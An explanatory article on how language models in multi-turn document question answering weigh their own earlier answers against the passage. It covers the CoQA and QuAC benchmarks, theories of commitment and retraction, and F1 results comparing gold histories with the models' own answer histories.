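# How language models choose between their earlier answers and the passage in document question answering

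## Answering successive questions about one passage

In conversational question answering, a language model answers a series of questions about a text, and later questions may build on earlier ones. A person gives the model a contract, a news article or a chapter, asks something about it, reads the reply and asks again. The text is the *passage*, and the earlier questions and answers, as they appear in the model's input, are the *history*. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) read 50 real chatbot conversations by hand and found that an opening text followed by queries about it was one of three prominent structures.

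From the second question on, the model can take facts from the passage or from its own earlier answers. Which source it uses affects the next answer only when an earlier answer is wrong.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, write the task as a formula:

$$A_i \sim \mathcal{M}(P, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}, Q_i)$$

Here P is the passage, Q_i is the question at turn i, A_i is the answer to it, and M is the model. The sign ~ means "drawn from". A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and the reply is one draw, so the same input can produce different answers. If the passage does not contain the answer, A_i is "cannot answer". The first turn has no history, so the right-hand side is just M(P, Q_1). By the third turn it is M(P, Q_1, A_1, Q_2, A_2, Q_3). A_1 was the model's output at the first turn but is now part of its input, and the formula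 does not rank it below P.

Li and colleagues also represent the human questioner, H, with the formula Q_i ~ H(Q_1, A_1, ..., Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}). The formula omits the passage, P, because their questioner has not seen it. A wrong answer can therefore affect both what the model reads and what the person asks at later turns.

An invented passage makes this concrete:

> Marta Lind founded the observatory in 1921 and ran it at first. Her brother Erik, who had trained in Uppsala, took over in 1934 and ran it until it closed in 1950.

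A user asks who ran the observatory when it closed, and the model answers "Marta Lind" when the right answer is Erik. The user, who may not have read the passage, doesn't notice the mistake and goes on to the next question. The model's input now contains both the passage and an answer that contradicts it.

### What the model receives at each turn

The model retains nothing of the exchange between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the full conversation every time. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same way. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, so that the program sends only the new message. The earlier turns are still part of the input, and OpenAI charges again for every earlier input token (a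 word or a piece of one) in the stored conversation.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, describes how the software turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens, usually with special markers at the start of each user or model turn. The model then continues the sequence. In the observatory conversation, the sequence would be, in order, a user marker, the passage, the question about the closing, a model marker, the earlier answer "Marta Lind", another user marker, the new question, and a last marker after which the model writes.

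Those two words usually appear in the sequence without any pointer to the sentence in the passage that produced them. Some reasoning models are a partial exception, since OpenAI's documentation describes a setting that carries the available reasoning from earlier turns into the next one. The marker also doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the words. Under Anthropic's guide, developers can supply synthetic replies in the model's name, and an experimenter can use the same method to write a *planted answer* into the model's earlier turn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, call the replies that accumulate in this way "self-generated assistant history". They treat it as a separate input, which they can edit without changing the user's messages.

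*Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes the typical task-oriented dialogue system of the time, the kind that books a restaurant table, as four modules. One of them, the state tracker, kept an explicit record of the essential information in the conversation so far. A plain chat model has no such module. Its only record of the *conversational state*, meaning what the conversation has settled (who is under discussion, what someone has asserted), is the history in its context. A wrong answer stays in that history, with any correction added later, whereas a tracker can overwrite a wrong entry.

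*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) attributes part of models' decline in long conversations to early misreadings, which can persist after the user corrects them. These are misreadings of what the user wants, so the finding does not transfer directly to misread passages, though the mechanism is the same in both cases, since the model's old output remains in the input.

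Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Single-Turn* that once a conversation's history no longer fits in the model's context window, a system has to cut it, summarise it or fetch parts of it from an outside memory. A page of text with a dozen short questions is far below that limit on current models.

### The datasets CoQA and QuAC

Much of what researchers know about the task comes from two 2018 datasets. For both, pairs of crowd workers discussed a passage in writing, with one asking questions and the other answering.

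In *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), both workers could see the passage. The answerer first highlighted part of it as evidence, called the rationale, and then edited that text into a natural reply. The dataset has 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations, and its answers average under three words. Both workers could see the earlier questions and answers, but not the earlier rationales. The answerers therefore worked from much the same kind of history as a chat model, which is also given its earlier answers without the evidence for them.

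In *QuAC*, Choi, He and colleagues (2018) gave the two workers unequal information. A "student" saw only a Wikipedia article's first paragraph and the title of one of its sections. A "teacher" saw the whole section and had to answer each question by selecting a continuous span of at most 30 tokens or marking the question unanswerable. The teacher also marked yes or no where that applied, and whether the point deserved a follow-up. The dataset has about 14,000 dialogues and 100,000 questions. A fifth of the questions have no answer in the text, compared with 1.3% in CoQA.

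A CoQA questioner can see the passage and check each answer immediately, as Reddy and colleagues note, but a QuAC student can't see it and will build the next question on the teacher's answer even when that answer is wrong. People who give a model a long report to avoid reading it are in the student's position. *Ditch the Gold Standard* prefers QuAC for a similar reason, because it is closer to real information-seeking.

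A CoQA answerer could reply "sixteen years" to a question about the observatory passage, but a QuAC teacher could not, because QuAC answers must be copied from the passage and the phrase doesn't appear there. Both datasets score systems on a *gold history*, which contains the human answers to earlier questions instead of the system's own, so a system's earlier mistakes never appear in its input.

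Newer benchmarks keep the multi-turn form but often replace the single passage with a collection that the system has to search. One of these, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), has a separate category for questions that make sense only with the earlier turns.

### Two uses of the history

Some questions can't be understood without the earlier questions and answers. In one CoQA conversation about an election, the questioner asks what the candidates are running for, gets the answer "Governor", and then asks "Where?" The earlier exchange makes clear that this means where the race takes place, which is Virginia. Without that exchange, the answer could also be Richmond, where one candidate is due to give a speech.

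Reddy and colleagues examined 150 CoQA questions for *coreference*, the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later "she". In 49.7% of the questions, an explicit word such as "he" or "it" referred back to the conversation. Another 19.8% depended on the conversation without such a word, as "Where?" does, and 30.5% made sense alone. In a sample of 100 QuAC questions, Choi and colleagues found that 86% needed context to settle a reference. Of these, 44% referred to something in the dialogue and 61% to the subject of the article, with some overlap. User turns in chats with today's models seem to depend on context about as often. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify user turns in many kinds of conversation and counted 36.4% as largely self-contained.

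Reddy and colleagues also measured how much worse people answer questions when they can't see the earlier conversation. They had people answer 300 questions of only one or two words, showed them varying amounts of that conversation, and scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Earlier turns shown | Human F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9 |
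| The previous turn | 79.8 |
| The last two turns | 85.3 |
| All | 86.4 |

The researchers picked these short questions because they were likely to depend on the history, so the drop would be smaller for questions in general. Still, one earlier turn recovers most of the loss, which suggests that people mainly need a recent reference point.

The model can also take the answer from the conversation history. If the user asks who ran the observatory last and later rephrases the question, the model can copy "Marta Lind" from its earlier answer. *Carry-over* means taking a fact from an earlier answer without checking it against the passage. *Re-grounding* means deriving the answer from the passage again, even though an earlier answer bears on it.

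A model can use an earlier answer to interpret a question and still take the fact from the passage. In another CoQA example, the questioner asks who a character named Bashti had forgotten, hears "the puppy", and asks "What was his name?" Only the earlier answer shows whom "his" refers to, but it doesn't give the name, so the answerer has to find that in the story. Deleting the model's earlier replies is therefore a poor general remedy for errors in them. *Agentic Context Management* reports that deletion removes those errors but fails when later turns refer back to the deleted replies.

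A model can need the earlier conversation to answer a request and still take too much from it. Huang and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user had received code for UMAP, a method for mapping complex data into few dimensions, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to a rival method. The model needed the earlier turns to identify what to rewrite. But when its previous reply was included, it also copied a distance setting that belonged to the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. One such case is little evidence of how often this happens.

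*When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction for conversations about video and audio clips. With "task-carrying" history, the model must apply an earlier question to a new clip, so the question is still relevant but its old answer may be out of date. The same situation arises in document question answering when a user pastes in a revised passage and asks, "And now?" With "evidence-carrying" history, the current question is about an earlier clip. This differs from carry-over in document question answering because the evidence is the clip itself, whereas in carry-over the model relies on its own earlier statement about the passage.

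Sun and colleagues also caution that when the old answer happens to fit the new clip, a correct reply does not show that the model inspected the clip. Likewise, with text, carry-over and re-grounding produce identical replies whenever the earlier answer agrees with the passage, so distinguishing them requires an earlier answer that is wrong or out of date.

### Three follow-ups to a wrong answer

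The observatory conversation provides one. Suppose that the user, having just read "Marta Lind", asks one of these questions next:

| Follow-up question | Answer from the passage | Answer if the model carries Marta over |
|---|---|---|
| "Who was the last director?" | Erik | Marta Lind |
| "Where had that person trained?" | Uppsala | Cannot answer |
| "How many years did the last director serve?" | 16 (1934 to 1950) | 29 (1921 to 1950) |

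"Who was the last director?" rephrases the original question, and a reader could answer it from the passage without seeing the earlier turns. If the model answers "Marta Lind" again, it could be repeating its earlier answer, or it could have reread the passage and made the same mistake. The reply alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

"Where had that person trained?" does need the history, and the model's earlier error has made "that person" ambiguous. It could mean whoever ran the observatory when it closed, which is Erik, who trained at Uppsala, or the person the model named, which is Marta, whose training the passage doesn't mention. Answering only "Uppsala" would be true of Erik, but the user would take it as a fact about Marta. Whether the model should also openly withdraw its earlier answer depends on what that answer committed it to.

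The question about years of service requires a small calculation, and the reply need not include the name. To get 29, the model has to count Marta's tenure up to 1950, past the handover in 1934. A model could also get 13 by keeping Marta as the last director but taking the end of her tenure from the passage. The number is therefore some evidence of how much the earlier error has affected the new answer.

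Both claims about the last director are in the model's context, so their disagreement is what *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls inter-context conflict. It is not context-memory conflict, where a text contradicts what the model learned in training. It also differs from cases where a user pressures the model to agree, because this user neither objects nor proposes an answer, and the wrong claim comes from the model's own earlier turn.

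## What an earlier answer commits the answerer to

An answer creates *commitments*, things that a listener can expect the speaker to stand by or openly withdraw. The wrong answer in the observatory conversation, "Marta Lind", creates three kinds. The model has asserted that Marta ran the observatory when it closed. It has made Marta the person the user will mean by a later "she" or "the director". It has also implied other facts, such as that Marta was still alive in 1950. The table gives a follow-up question for each kind, with the answers that carry-over and re-grounding would produce.

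| Commitment | Follow-up question | Carry-over | Re-grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted: Marta ran the observatory when it closed | "Was the founder still in charge at the end?" | Yes | No, her brother Erik was |
| Referent: "she" means Marta | "When did she start running it?" | 1921 | 1921 for Marta, 1934 for the last director |
| Implied: Marta was alive in 1950 | "Was Marta still alive in 1950?" | Yes | Cannot answer |

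For the asserted claim, the two methods give opposite answers, and the passage shows which is right. A wrong referent is harder to correct. Marta did start running the observatory in 1921, so a model that carefully looks up her dates will report 1921, and the user will take that as the year the last director started. Re-grounding helps here only if the model also rechecks who the last director was.

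The passage gives no date for Marta's death, so it does not contradict the implied fact. Checking whether old answers conflict with the passage would miss this error, but checking whether the passage supports them would find it.

Philosophers and psychologists have explained why listeners hold speakers to what they have said, and what happens when a speaker takes a statement back. Their accounts describe conversations between people, so they aren't evidence of how language models behave. They still apply to models as norms, because users read a model's replies as turns in a conversation.

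### Hamblin's commitment stores

The philosopher Charles Hamblin modelled a dialogue as an exchange of moves in which each participant has a *commitment store*, a set of propositions that grows and shrinks as the dialogue goes on. Walton and Johnson (2011), in *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*, define a commitment as a proposition that someone has "gone on record as accepting", and contrast it with belief, which is private. This definition suits a language model because the history records the model's claim that Marta was the last director, whether or not the model believes it.

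Hamblin's system has an explicit move for retraction, which Krabbe (1999) describes in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*. A participant who says "No commitment S" removes the proposition S from their commitment store. If a participant's store contains both S and its opposite, the other can say "Resolve S" to demand that they give up one of them, and the duty to choose starts with that demand.

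In document question answering, the user may never make this demand. If the model names Marta at one turn and Erik at a later one, the user can see the contradiction and ask about it. But if the model has named only Marta, its answer contradicts the passage, and a user who hasn't read the passage can't see that. A norm for this task therefore has to be stricter than Hamblin's rule and require the model to withdraw a wrong answer without being asked.

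Krabbe thinks that people have two conflicting intuitions about retraction, and that both are sound. One is that retraction is disruptive, because it removes something the other party was counting on. The other is that a person who never retracts anything, even when faced with good arguments, is hardly reasonable. Krabbe is writing about critical discussion, in which each side tries to convince the other, and he expects other kinds of dialogue to need different rules. Someone asking about a document isn't trying to win an argument, so there is less reason to restrict retraction in document question answering. A model should still be careful about retracting an earlier answer, because the user relies on it.

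Krabbe distinguishes an *assertion*, which the speaker must defend if asked, from a *concession*, which the speaker accepts without any duty to defend it. The model's answer "Marta Lind" is an assertion. If the user accepts it on trust, that is closer to a concession. When the user later writes "since Marta ran it at the end", the user is repeating the model's claim without adding any support for it.

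The other distinction concerns what else a speaker gives up when withdrawing a claim. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter predicts fine skating weather because John says the almanac predicts it. Olga questions the almanac, and Peter stops relying on it. Under the rule Krabbe proposes, Peter also drops his claims about John, which only served that argument. He keeps the prediction and can support it with weather reports instead.

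The same thing can happen with answers about the observatory. Suppose the user had asked whether the last director belonged to the founder's family, and the model had replied, "Yes, she was the founder." Once the model withdraws Marta as its answer, that reason no longer holds, but the "yes" is still right because Erik was the founder's brother. If the model had also said that the last director served for 29 years, nothing in the passage would support that number. After a retraction, the model has to check the passage for new support for each answer that depended on the withdrawn one, because deleting them all would discard some that are correct.

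### Lewis's conversational score

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game. At any moment the game has a score, which determines what counts as correct play, and the players' moves change the score by rule. A conversation has a score too. Its components include what the participants presuppose and how prominent various people and things are. If s is the score at one time and c is the course of the conversation from then on, the later score s′ depends on both:

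$$s' = f(s, c)$$

Lewis puts this in words, and allows that the rules may only narrow s′ down to a set of possible scores.

The score of a conversation tends to adjust so that whatever someone says becomes acceptable, which Lewis calls *accommodation*. Baseball doesn't work this way, since a batter who walks to first base after three balls does not turn them into four. In conversation, if a remark requires a presupposition that the participants don't yet share, the presupposition comes into existence, "provided that nobody objects".

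The content of a passage is like the baseball score. Even if the user and the model come to treat Marta as the last director in their conversation, Erik is still the last director in the text. *Lewis*, a lecture handout on the paper, raises the question of whether accommodation only fills gaps or can also make people reject what they already believed. For a user who hasn't read the passage, the false claim fills a gap, but the model has grounds to object because its input contains the contrary sentence.

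Accommodation also affects reference. For Lewis, "the F" refers to the most prominent F in the conversation, even if there are others. He imagines talking in a room with a cat called Bruce, so "the cat" means Bruce. After several sentences about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, "the cat" means Albert. If he then says that the cat is about to pounce on the listener, "the cat" means Bruce again, because Albert is too far away to do that.

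By this account, the answer "Marta Lind" makes Marta the most prominent director, so "the director" in the next question refers to her. This holds even if the user asks where the director had trained and the passage has an answer only for Erik. Accommodation would shift the reference to Erik if the question were otherwise unacceptable, but it is an acceptable question from someone who believes that Marta was the director. The model is not justified in silently changing the referent just because the passage contains a fact about someone else.

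Lewis's paper shows that a referent can remain available after someone denies the statement that introduced it, though the paper has no separate rule for retraction. If one person says that a cat is on the lawn, another can reply, "No, it's on the sidewalk", and "it" still refers to that cat. Likewise, after the model retracts its claim about the closing, the user can keep asking about "her", and the model should answer about Marta.

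*Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) treats a retraction as a proposal to restore the participants' common ground to an earlier state, which they can work out from the record of the conversation. The other party can reject the proposal. The user's question was still open before the model named Marta, so a retraction alone leaves the user without an answer, and the model also needs to give the right one.

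Hamblin's and Lewis's accounts are compatible. *Scorekeeping* (2018) argues that asserting something both proposes adding it to the shared information and commits the speaker to it. So when a model has given a wrong answer, it has to take back its claim, and the user has to stop relying on it. The model can get the user to do so only by telling them the answer was wrong.

### Clark and Brennan on common ground

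*Common ground* is what the participants in a conversation mutually know, believe or assume. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the process of adding to it *grounding*. Two people ground an utterance by establishing that the listener has understood it. In document question answering, however, an answer is grounded if the passage supports it. Two people can easily establish that a false answer has been understood even though the passage doesn't support it.

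On their account, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it. The two must reach the mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The evidence may be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a relevant next turn. A listener can accept an utterance in this sense without agreeing with it. In one of their recorded exchanges, A asks whether B knew that mother had been drinking, and B replies that she probably hadn't been drinking at all. B disputes the claim, but the reply shows that B understood the question.

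When the user reads "Marta Lind" and asks when she started running the observatory, this relevant next turn shows that the user has understood the answer. It also makes the model's claim about Marta part of the conversation's common ground and fixes the referent, without anyone checking the passage. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports that people usually accept a noun phrase by simply letting the next contribution begin.

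*Contributing to Discourse*, the paper by Clark and Schaefer that supplied the two-phase model, quotes Lewis on how presuppositions change and adds that participants' presuppositions usually don't differ too drastically. With a long document, the user's and the model's presuppositions can differ a great deal, since the model has the whole text in its input and the user may have read none of it.

Clark and Brennan treat taking something back as a kind of *repair*. Speakers prefer to start and make repairs to their own utterances themselves, which usually takes less joint effort than waiting for the listener to do it. A listener's repair can also be quick. In one recording, A mentions "a man called Annegra", B says "Yeah, Allegra", and A repeats the right name and continues. Most of their examples are slips and misunderstandings, but the point about effort also applies to factual errors. B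 could correct A because B knew the name, but the observatory user doesn't know about Erik, so only the model can make the repair unless the user reads the passage.

Sometimes the right action does depend on whether the listener accepted what was proposed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents distinguish arrangements a user has accepted from ones the agent only proposed. For example, an agent might offer to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user agrees, and in the other the user moves on without responding. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. With the full conversation history available, four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, handled both versions correctly in only 3% to 14% of the pairs of conversations.

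Those are failures to track consent, and a user's consent has no bearing on who ran the observatory. If the user writes "OK, thanks" after the model answers "Marta Lind", the model has no more reason to trust that answer than before. But the experiment is still a warning that a model may not treat a statement according to its status, even when the history contains the statement in full.

### The right response in five cases

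Suppose the model correctly answered "Erik Lind" and the user then asks, "Where had he trained?" The right reply is "Uppsala", with no comment on the earlier turn. The model uses the conversation history to identify "he" and the passage to find where he trained. But a correct earlier answer doesn't guarantee that the passage can answer the next question. If the user asks when Erik died, the passage shows only that he lived until at least 1950, because he ran the observatory until then.

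If the earlier answer contradicts the passage, the model should withdraw it and give the right one before building on either. If the user asks "When did she start running it?", the model could reply that its earlier answer was wrong, that Erik, not Marta, ran the observatory when it closed, and that Marta started in 1921 and Erik in 1934. This corrects the false claim and covers both people the user might mean. The earlier answer also implied that Marta was alive in 1950, which is now unsupported, but the model needs to mention this only if the conversation has relied on it.

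The model's obligation is less clear when the next question doesn't involve the error, as with "When was the observatory founded?" The model can answer "1921" without relying on anything false. Hamblin's rule requires nothing more, since nobody has asked the model to choose between its earlier answer and the passage. But the user wants to know what the passage says and can't discover the error alone, so a model that has noticed it should probably say so. This doesn't require the model to recheck every earlier answer at every turn, which would take a lot of computation in a long conversation.

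A passage can also allow two readings. The observatory passage states that Marta ran the place "at first" and that Erik took over in 1934. The natural reading is that Marta ran it until then, but someone else could have served in between. Suppose the user asked how long Marta was in charge and the model answered "thirteen years". If the user now asks whom Erik took over from, the model should keep to its reading and say "Marta". If the user asks whether anyone outside the family ever ran the observatory, the answer depends on the reading. The model should then qualify its earlier answer, without withdrawing it, by explaining that thirteen years assumed Marta stayed until 1934 and that the passage doesn't rule out another director.

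Some follow-ups presuppose the false answer. The user might ask, "What did Marta do after she lost the job in the closure?" The passage doesn't include what Marta did after 1950, so it would be true to reply that the information isn't there. But that reply would be a bad one because it doesn't correct the presupposition. By Lewis's rule, a presupposition becomes accepted when nobody objects, so the user would become more confident that Marta still had the job at the closure. The reply should state that Erik was the director by then and that the model's earlier answer had suggested otherwise. If it left out the earlier answer, the model would seem to be correcting the user's mistake.

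Tests of document question answering can easily miss this problem. In QuAC, where answers must be copied from the passage, "cannot answer" would be the correct response to the question about Marta's job, and a model would have no way to object to what the question assumes.

Finally, the user may replace the passage after the answer. Suppose the model correctly named Erik, and the user then pastes in a revised text in which Erik retired in 1946 and his assistant, Karin Holm, ran the observatory until it closed. If the user asks again who ran it at the end, the model should answer "Karin Holm" and note that this differs from the earlier text. It doesn't need to apologise, and calling the old answer a mistake would misinform the user about the old text. Lewis observes, in a different context, that "It is morning", said in the morning, doesn't contradict "It is afternoon", said in the afternoon.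 The model should still recalculate anything it derived from the old text, so Erik's sixteen years as director become twelve.

Developers' published norms are relevant to some of these cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), since revised, separates two risks that are easy to confuse when an answer is wrong. The assistant may misunderstand the task, and the remedies for this include asking clarifying questions. It may also understand the task but make a mistake in carrying it out, which the Spec calls an execution error.

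The answer "Marta Lind" is an execution error if the model understood the question but misread the passage. If the model took "ran it" to mean "owned it", it misunderstood the task, and asking the user what the phrase meant might have prevented the error. The type of error alone doesn't determine how a model should correct an answer the user has already read. The *Model Spec* describes its defaults as unsuitable for some users and contexts, so practice may differ between, say, a legal review and a casual chat.

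### Whether open correction satisfies both sides

One reason to keep to an earlier answer is that the user may have relied on it, for example by drafting a paragraph around it or asking more questions based on it. Each time the answer changes, the user has to go back over that work. Another reason is that moving between equally good readings confuses people. Lewis concedes that his own monologue about the cats is hard to follow because what "the cat" refers to keeps changing.

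There is some experimental support for this kind of conservatism. Liu, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Surprise*, start from the theory of conceptual pacts, on which conversation partners hold on to a shared interpretation and don't renegotiate it at every mismatch. They trained small models to follow conversations about a photograph and then pick out the photograph from a set. At each turn t, the model combined its previous estimate of which parts of the picture the speakers meant, e_{t−1}, with an estimate from the latest utterance alone, ê_t:

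$$e_t = (1 - \rho_t)\, e_{t-1} + \rho_t\, \hat{e}_t$$

The weight ρ_t lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more revision. When the size of the mismatch between the two estimates set the weight, the model ranked the right photograph first only 0.9% of the time. A learned weight that also took account of uncertainty raised this to 11.2%, which was no better than the 11.7% from slow, steady revision with a constant weight of 0.1.

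The result fits the case of two readings better than the case of a contradiction. Each remark about a photograph is partial evidence, so it makes sense to let the remarks accumulate. But the statement that Erik ran the observatory until it closed fully answers who ran it at the end, so that one sentence is enough to overturn the earlier answer.

Randomness in language models is another reason to keep to an earlier reading of an ambiguous passage. A model that derives its answer again may choose the other reading by chance, and the user would see the answer change even though nothing else had changed. A model should therefore change its answer only for a reason it can point to in the text.

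But the user asked what the passage says. The earlier answer was only a report of that, and it adds no evidence beyond what the passage contains. Lewis holds that confusing shifts of reference are not as bad as falsity. The user's reliance on the earlier answer is also a weaker reason to stand by it than it first seems, because the more they have relied on a false answer, the more they stand to lose if they aren't told it is false.

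When the earlier answer contradicts the passage, an open correction lets the user learn both what the passage says and which earlier statement to stop relying on. If the model silently switched to Erik, the user would learn only what the passage says. They could scroll back and find two different directors, with no indication of which to believe. A user who didn't scroll back might not notice the change and might leave Marta's name in the draft.

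When a passage supports two readings equally well, there is no error to correct, and announcing a correction would be misleading. The model serves the user better by keeping its reading and disclosing it when it starts to matter. Open correction also can't undo what has happened outside the conversation. If the user has already sent Marta's name to a colleague, the correction only lets them know that they need to write again.

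The larger difficulty is that the second reading can also be wrong. A model that had correctly answered "Erik" might later misread the passage and say that the last director was Marta. The user would probably trust this more than an ordinary answer, since it looks like the result of a careful check. The model can reduce that risk by quoting the sentence on which it bases the correction. A user who hasn't read the whole document can still read that sentence, and in this case would see that the correction was false.

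## What happens when a system's own answers replace the human ones

Because CoQA and QuAC score systems on a gold history, the error "Marta Lind" would never have reached the next turn. Li and colleagues write this standard test as

$$A_i \sim \mathcal{M}(P, Q_1^*, A_1^*, \ldots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}^*, Q_i^*)$$

where a star marks a question or answer that people wrote in advance. Apart from the occasional human mistake, every earlier answer in this input agrees with the passage, so carry-over costs a model nothing.

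Between 2020 and 2023, several groups removed the stars from the answers:

$$A_i \sim \mathcal{M}(P, Q_1^*, A_1, \ldots, Q_{i-1}^*, A_{i-1}, Q_i^*)$$

A conversation history that contains the system's own answers instead of the human ones is an *own-answer history*, which the papers call "predicted history". The questions are still marked with stars because people wrote them for a conversation that may have gone differently.

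The models in this work were small, and most answered by selecting a stretch of the passage. Their scores don't indicate how often a current chat model makes mistakes, but the problems with the tests apply to any model.

Reddy and colleagues had already run into one of these problems with people when they built CoQA. When new workers answered questions from an existing conversation, their answers drifted from the original ones and the later questions stopped making sense. The researchers then showed workers the original answer after each turn, which raised human scores by 5.4% in a pilot. The human scores on CoQA therefore also depend on a gold history.

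### How F1 scores an answer

F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The papers usually multiply F1 by 100. If the reference is "Marta's brother Erik" and the model answers "Erik", precision is 1, recall is a third and F1 is 50. The answer "Marta Lind" also gets 50 when the reference is "Erik Lind", although it names the wrong person.

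CoQA and QuAC score each answer by its best match among several human answers. On an unanswerable QuAC question, "cannot answer" earns full marks and anything else earns zero. People score 88.8 on CoQA and about 81 on QuAC, so even a very good system would fall well short of 100.

### Compounding errors on CoQA

Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, tested SDNet, which was trained on gold histories and used the two previous answers as context. When its own answers replaced the human ones, its F1 on CoQA fell from 76.0 to 71.6, with a loss in each of the five kinds of text. They attribute the drop to *exposure bias*, meaning that a model trained only on correct histories hasn't learned to cope with its own mistakes. One wrong answer therefore makes the next more likely to be wrong.

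One example uses a story about a girl and her dog in the woods. When asked how the dog felt, the model answered "little", while the human answer was "acting very interested". The next question was "How did he feel?" With the human answer in the history, the model replied "was acting very interested". With its own answer there instead, it replied "was thinking of turning back", which is how the girl felt in the story.

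The gold history already contained the right answer to that second question, so the model's correct answer is poor evidence that it used the story. The model's failure seems to come from losing track of who the question was about. It wasn't carry-over, since the model didn't repeat "little".

A breakdown by question length points the same way. It comes from a separate experiment on the children's stories, where scores were lower overall:

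| Tokens in the question | F1, gold history | F1, own answers | F1, own answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | 63.4 | 38.2 | 48.2 |
| 3 to 4 | 59.9 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| 5 to 6 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 62.0 |
| 7 to 9 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
| 10 or more | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

Scores fell by 25 points on the shortest questions and did not fall at all on the longest. A question like "Where?" makes sense only with the conversation history, whereas a long question usually names the people it is about. If the model had mainly been copying old facts, scores on long questions should have fallen too. The group of longest questions is probably small, so its result may be partly luck, but the trend runs through all five groups.

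The last column shows the effect of Mandya and colleagues' remedy, a version of *scheduled sampling*. They first trained the model on gold histories as usual, then trained it further, tossing a coin for each earlier question to decide whether the history contained the human answer or the model's own answer from the previous pass through the data. On the children's stories, this raised F1 with the model's own answers in the history from 54.1 to 59.1, compared with 61.6 with a gold history. Starting to mix in the model's answers early in training barely helped.

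That is two-thirds of the gap. In the other four kinds of text, the same method closed between a fifth and two-fifths of it. The retrained model also went through the data up to twice as often. Without a comparison model given the same extra training on gold histories, it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the coin tosses.

### Where the last answer stood in the passage

Models trained on QuAC also used the history to locate answers in the passage. Chiang, Ye and Chen (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Content Understanding in Conversational Question Answering*, trained a version of the FlowQA model that was given the previous answer's position in the passage, but not its words or the earlier questions. It scored 62.4, compared with 64.4 for the full model and 54.1 for a version with no history, so most of the benefit of the history came from the position.

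In QuAC, the location of the last answer is a good hint to the next one, which Choi and colleagues found is usually in the same part of the passage or a neighbouring part. When Chiang and colleagues repeated each answer's sentence in the passage, which moved the next answer further away without changing the meaning, the full FlowQA model's score dropped to 53.3. A wrong earlier answer could lower the score in a similar way by directing the model to the wrong paragraph, even if the model took no fact from that answer. On CoQA, FlowQA hardly relied on location.

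Siblini, Sayil and Kessaci (2021), in *Towards a more Robust Evaluation for Conversational Question Answering*, studied two QuAC systems built on BERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. Both systems mark the words of the passage that earlier answers used, and the second, BERT-PHAE, also marks which turn each answer came from. When the systems' own answers replaced the human ones, the first system's score fell from 63.4 to 53.5 and the second's from 64.4 to 54.2. Plain BERT, which uses no history, scored about 54, so the history no longer improved the scores.

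The systems had also learned to avoid text already given as an answer. This works well on QuAC, where answers to different questions seldom overlap. Siblini and colleagues tested for this avoidance by marking the correct answer to the current question as if the system had already given it. The first system's score fell from 63.4 to 41.7.

This "filtering behavior" is the opposite of carry-over. Suppose such a system had wrongly named Marta as the last director, and the user then asked who founded the observatory. Marta is now the right answer, but the system would tend to get this question wrong too, because it avoids repeating its earlier answer.

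Gradually replacing the human answers with BERT-PHAE's own during training raised its score to 58.1 when it was given its own earlier answers. But a simpler model that received the earlier questions without any answers scored 58.3.

### Four models in conversation with people

In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li and colleagues compared such scores with human judgments for four models. The one they call BERT receives the last two turns with the passage. GraphFlow represents links between the question, history and passage as a graph. HAM gives more weight to the relevant earlier turns, and ExCorD also trains on questions rewritten to make sense on their own.

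Crowd workers discussed 100 QuAC passages with these models, producing 1,446 conversations with 15,059 question-answer pairs. A worker who hadn't seen the passage asked eight to twelve questions, then read it and judged the answers. Workers tended to mark "cannot answer" as wrong without checking, and to accept any date as the answer to a "when" question. Because of this bias, the researchers had two more people judge each conversation and took the majority view. Ordinary users probably accept answers for being the right type more often than these workers did, since the workers were paid to judge and had the passage in front of them.

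| Model | F1, gold history | F1, own answers | Drop | Answers people judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 8.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 15.3 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 8.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 6.5 | 87.9% |

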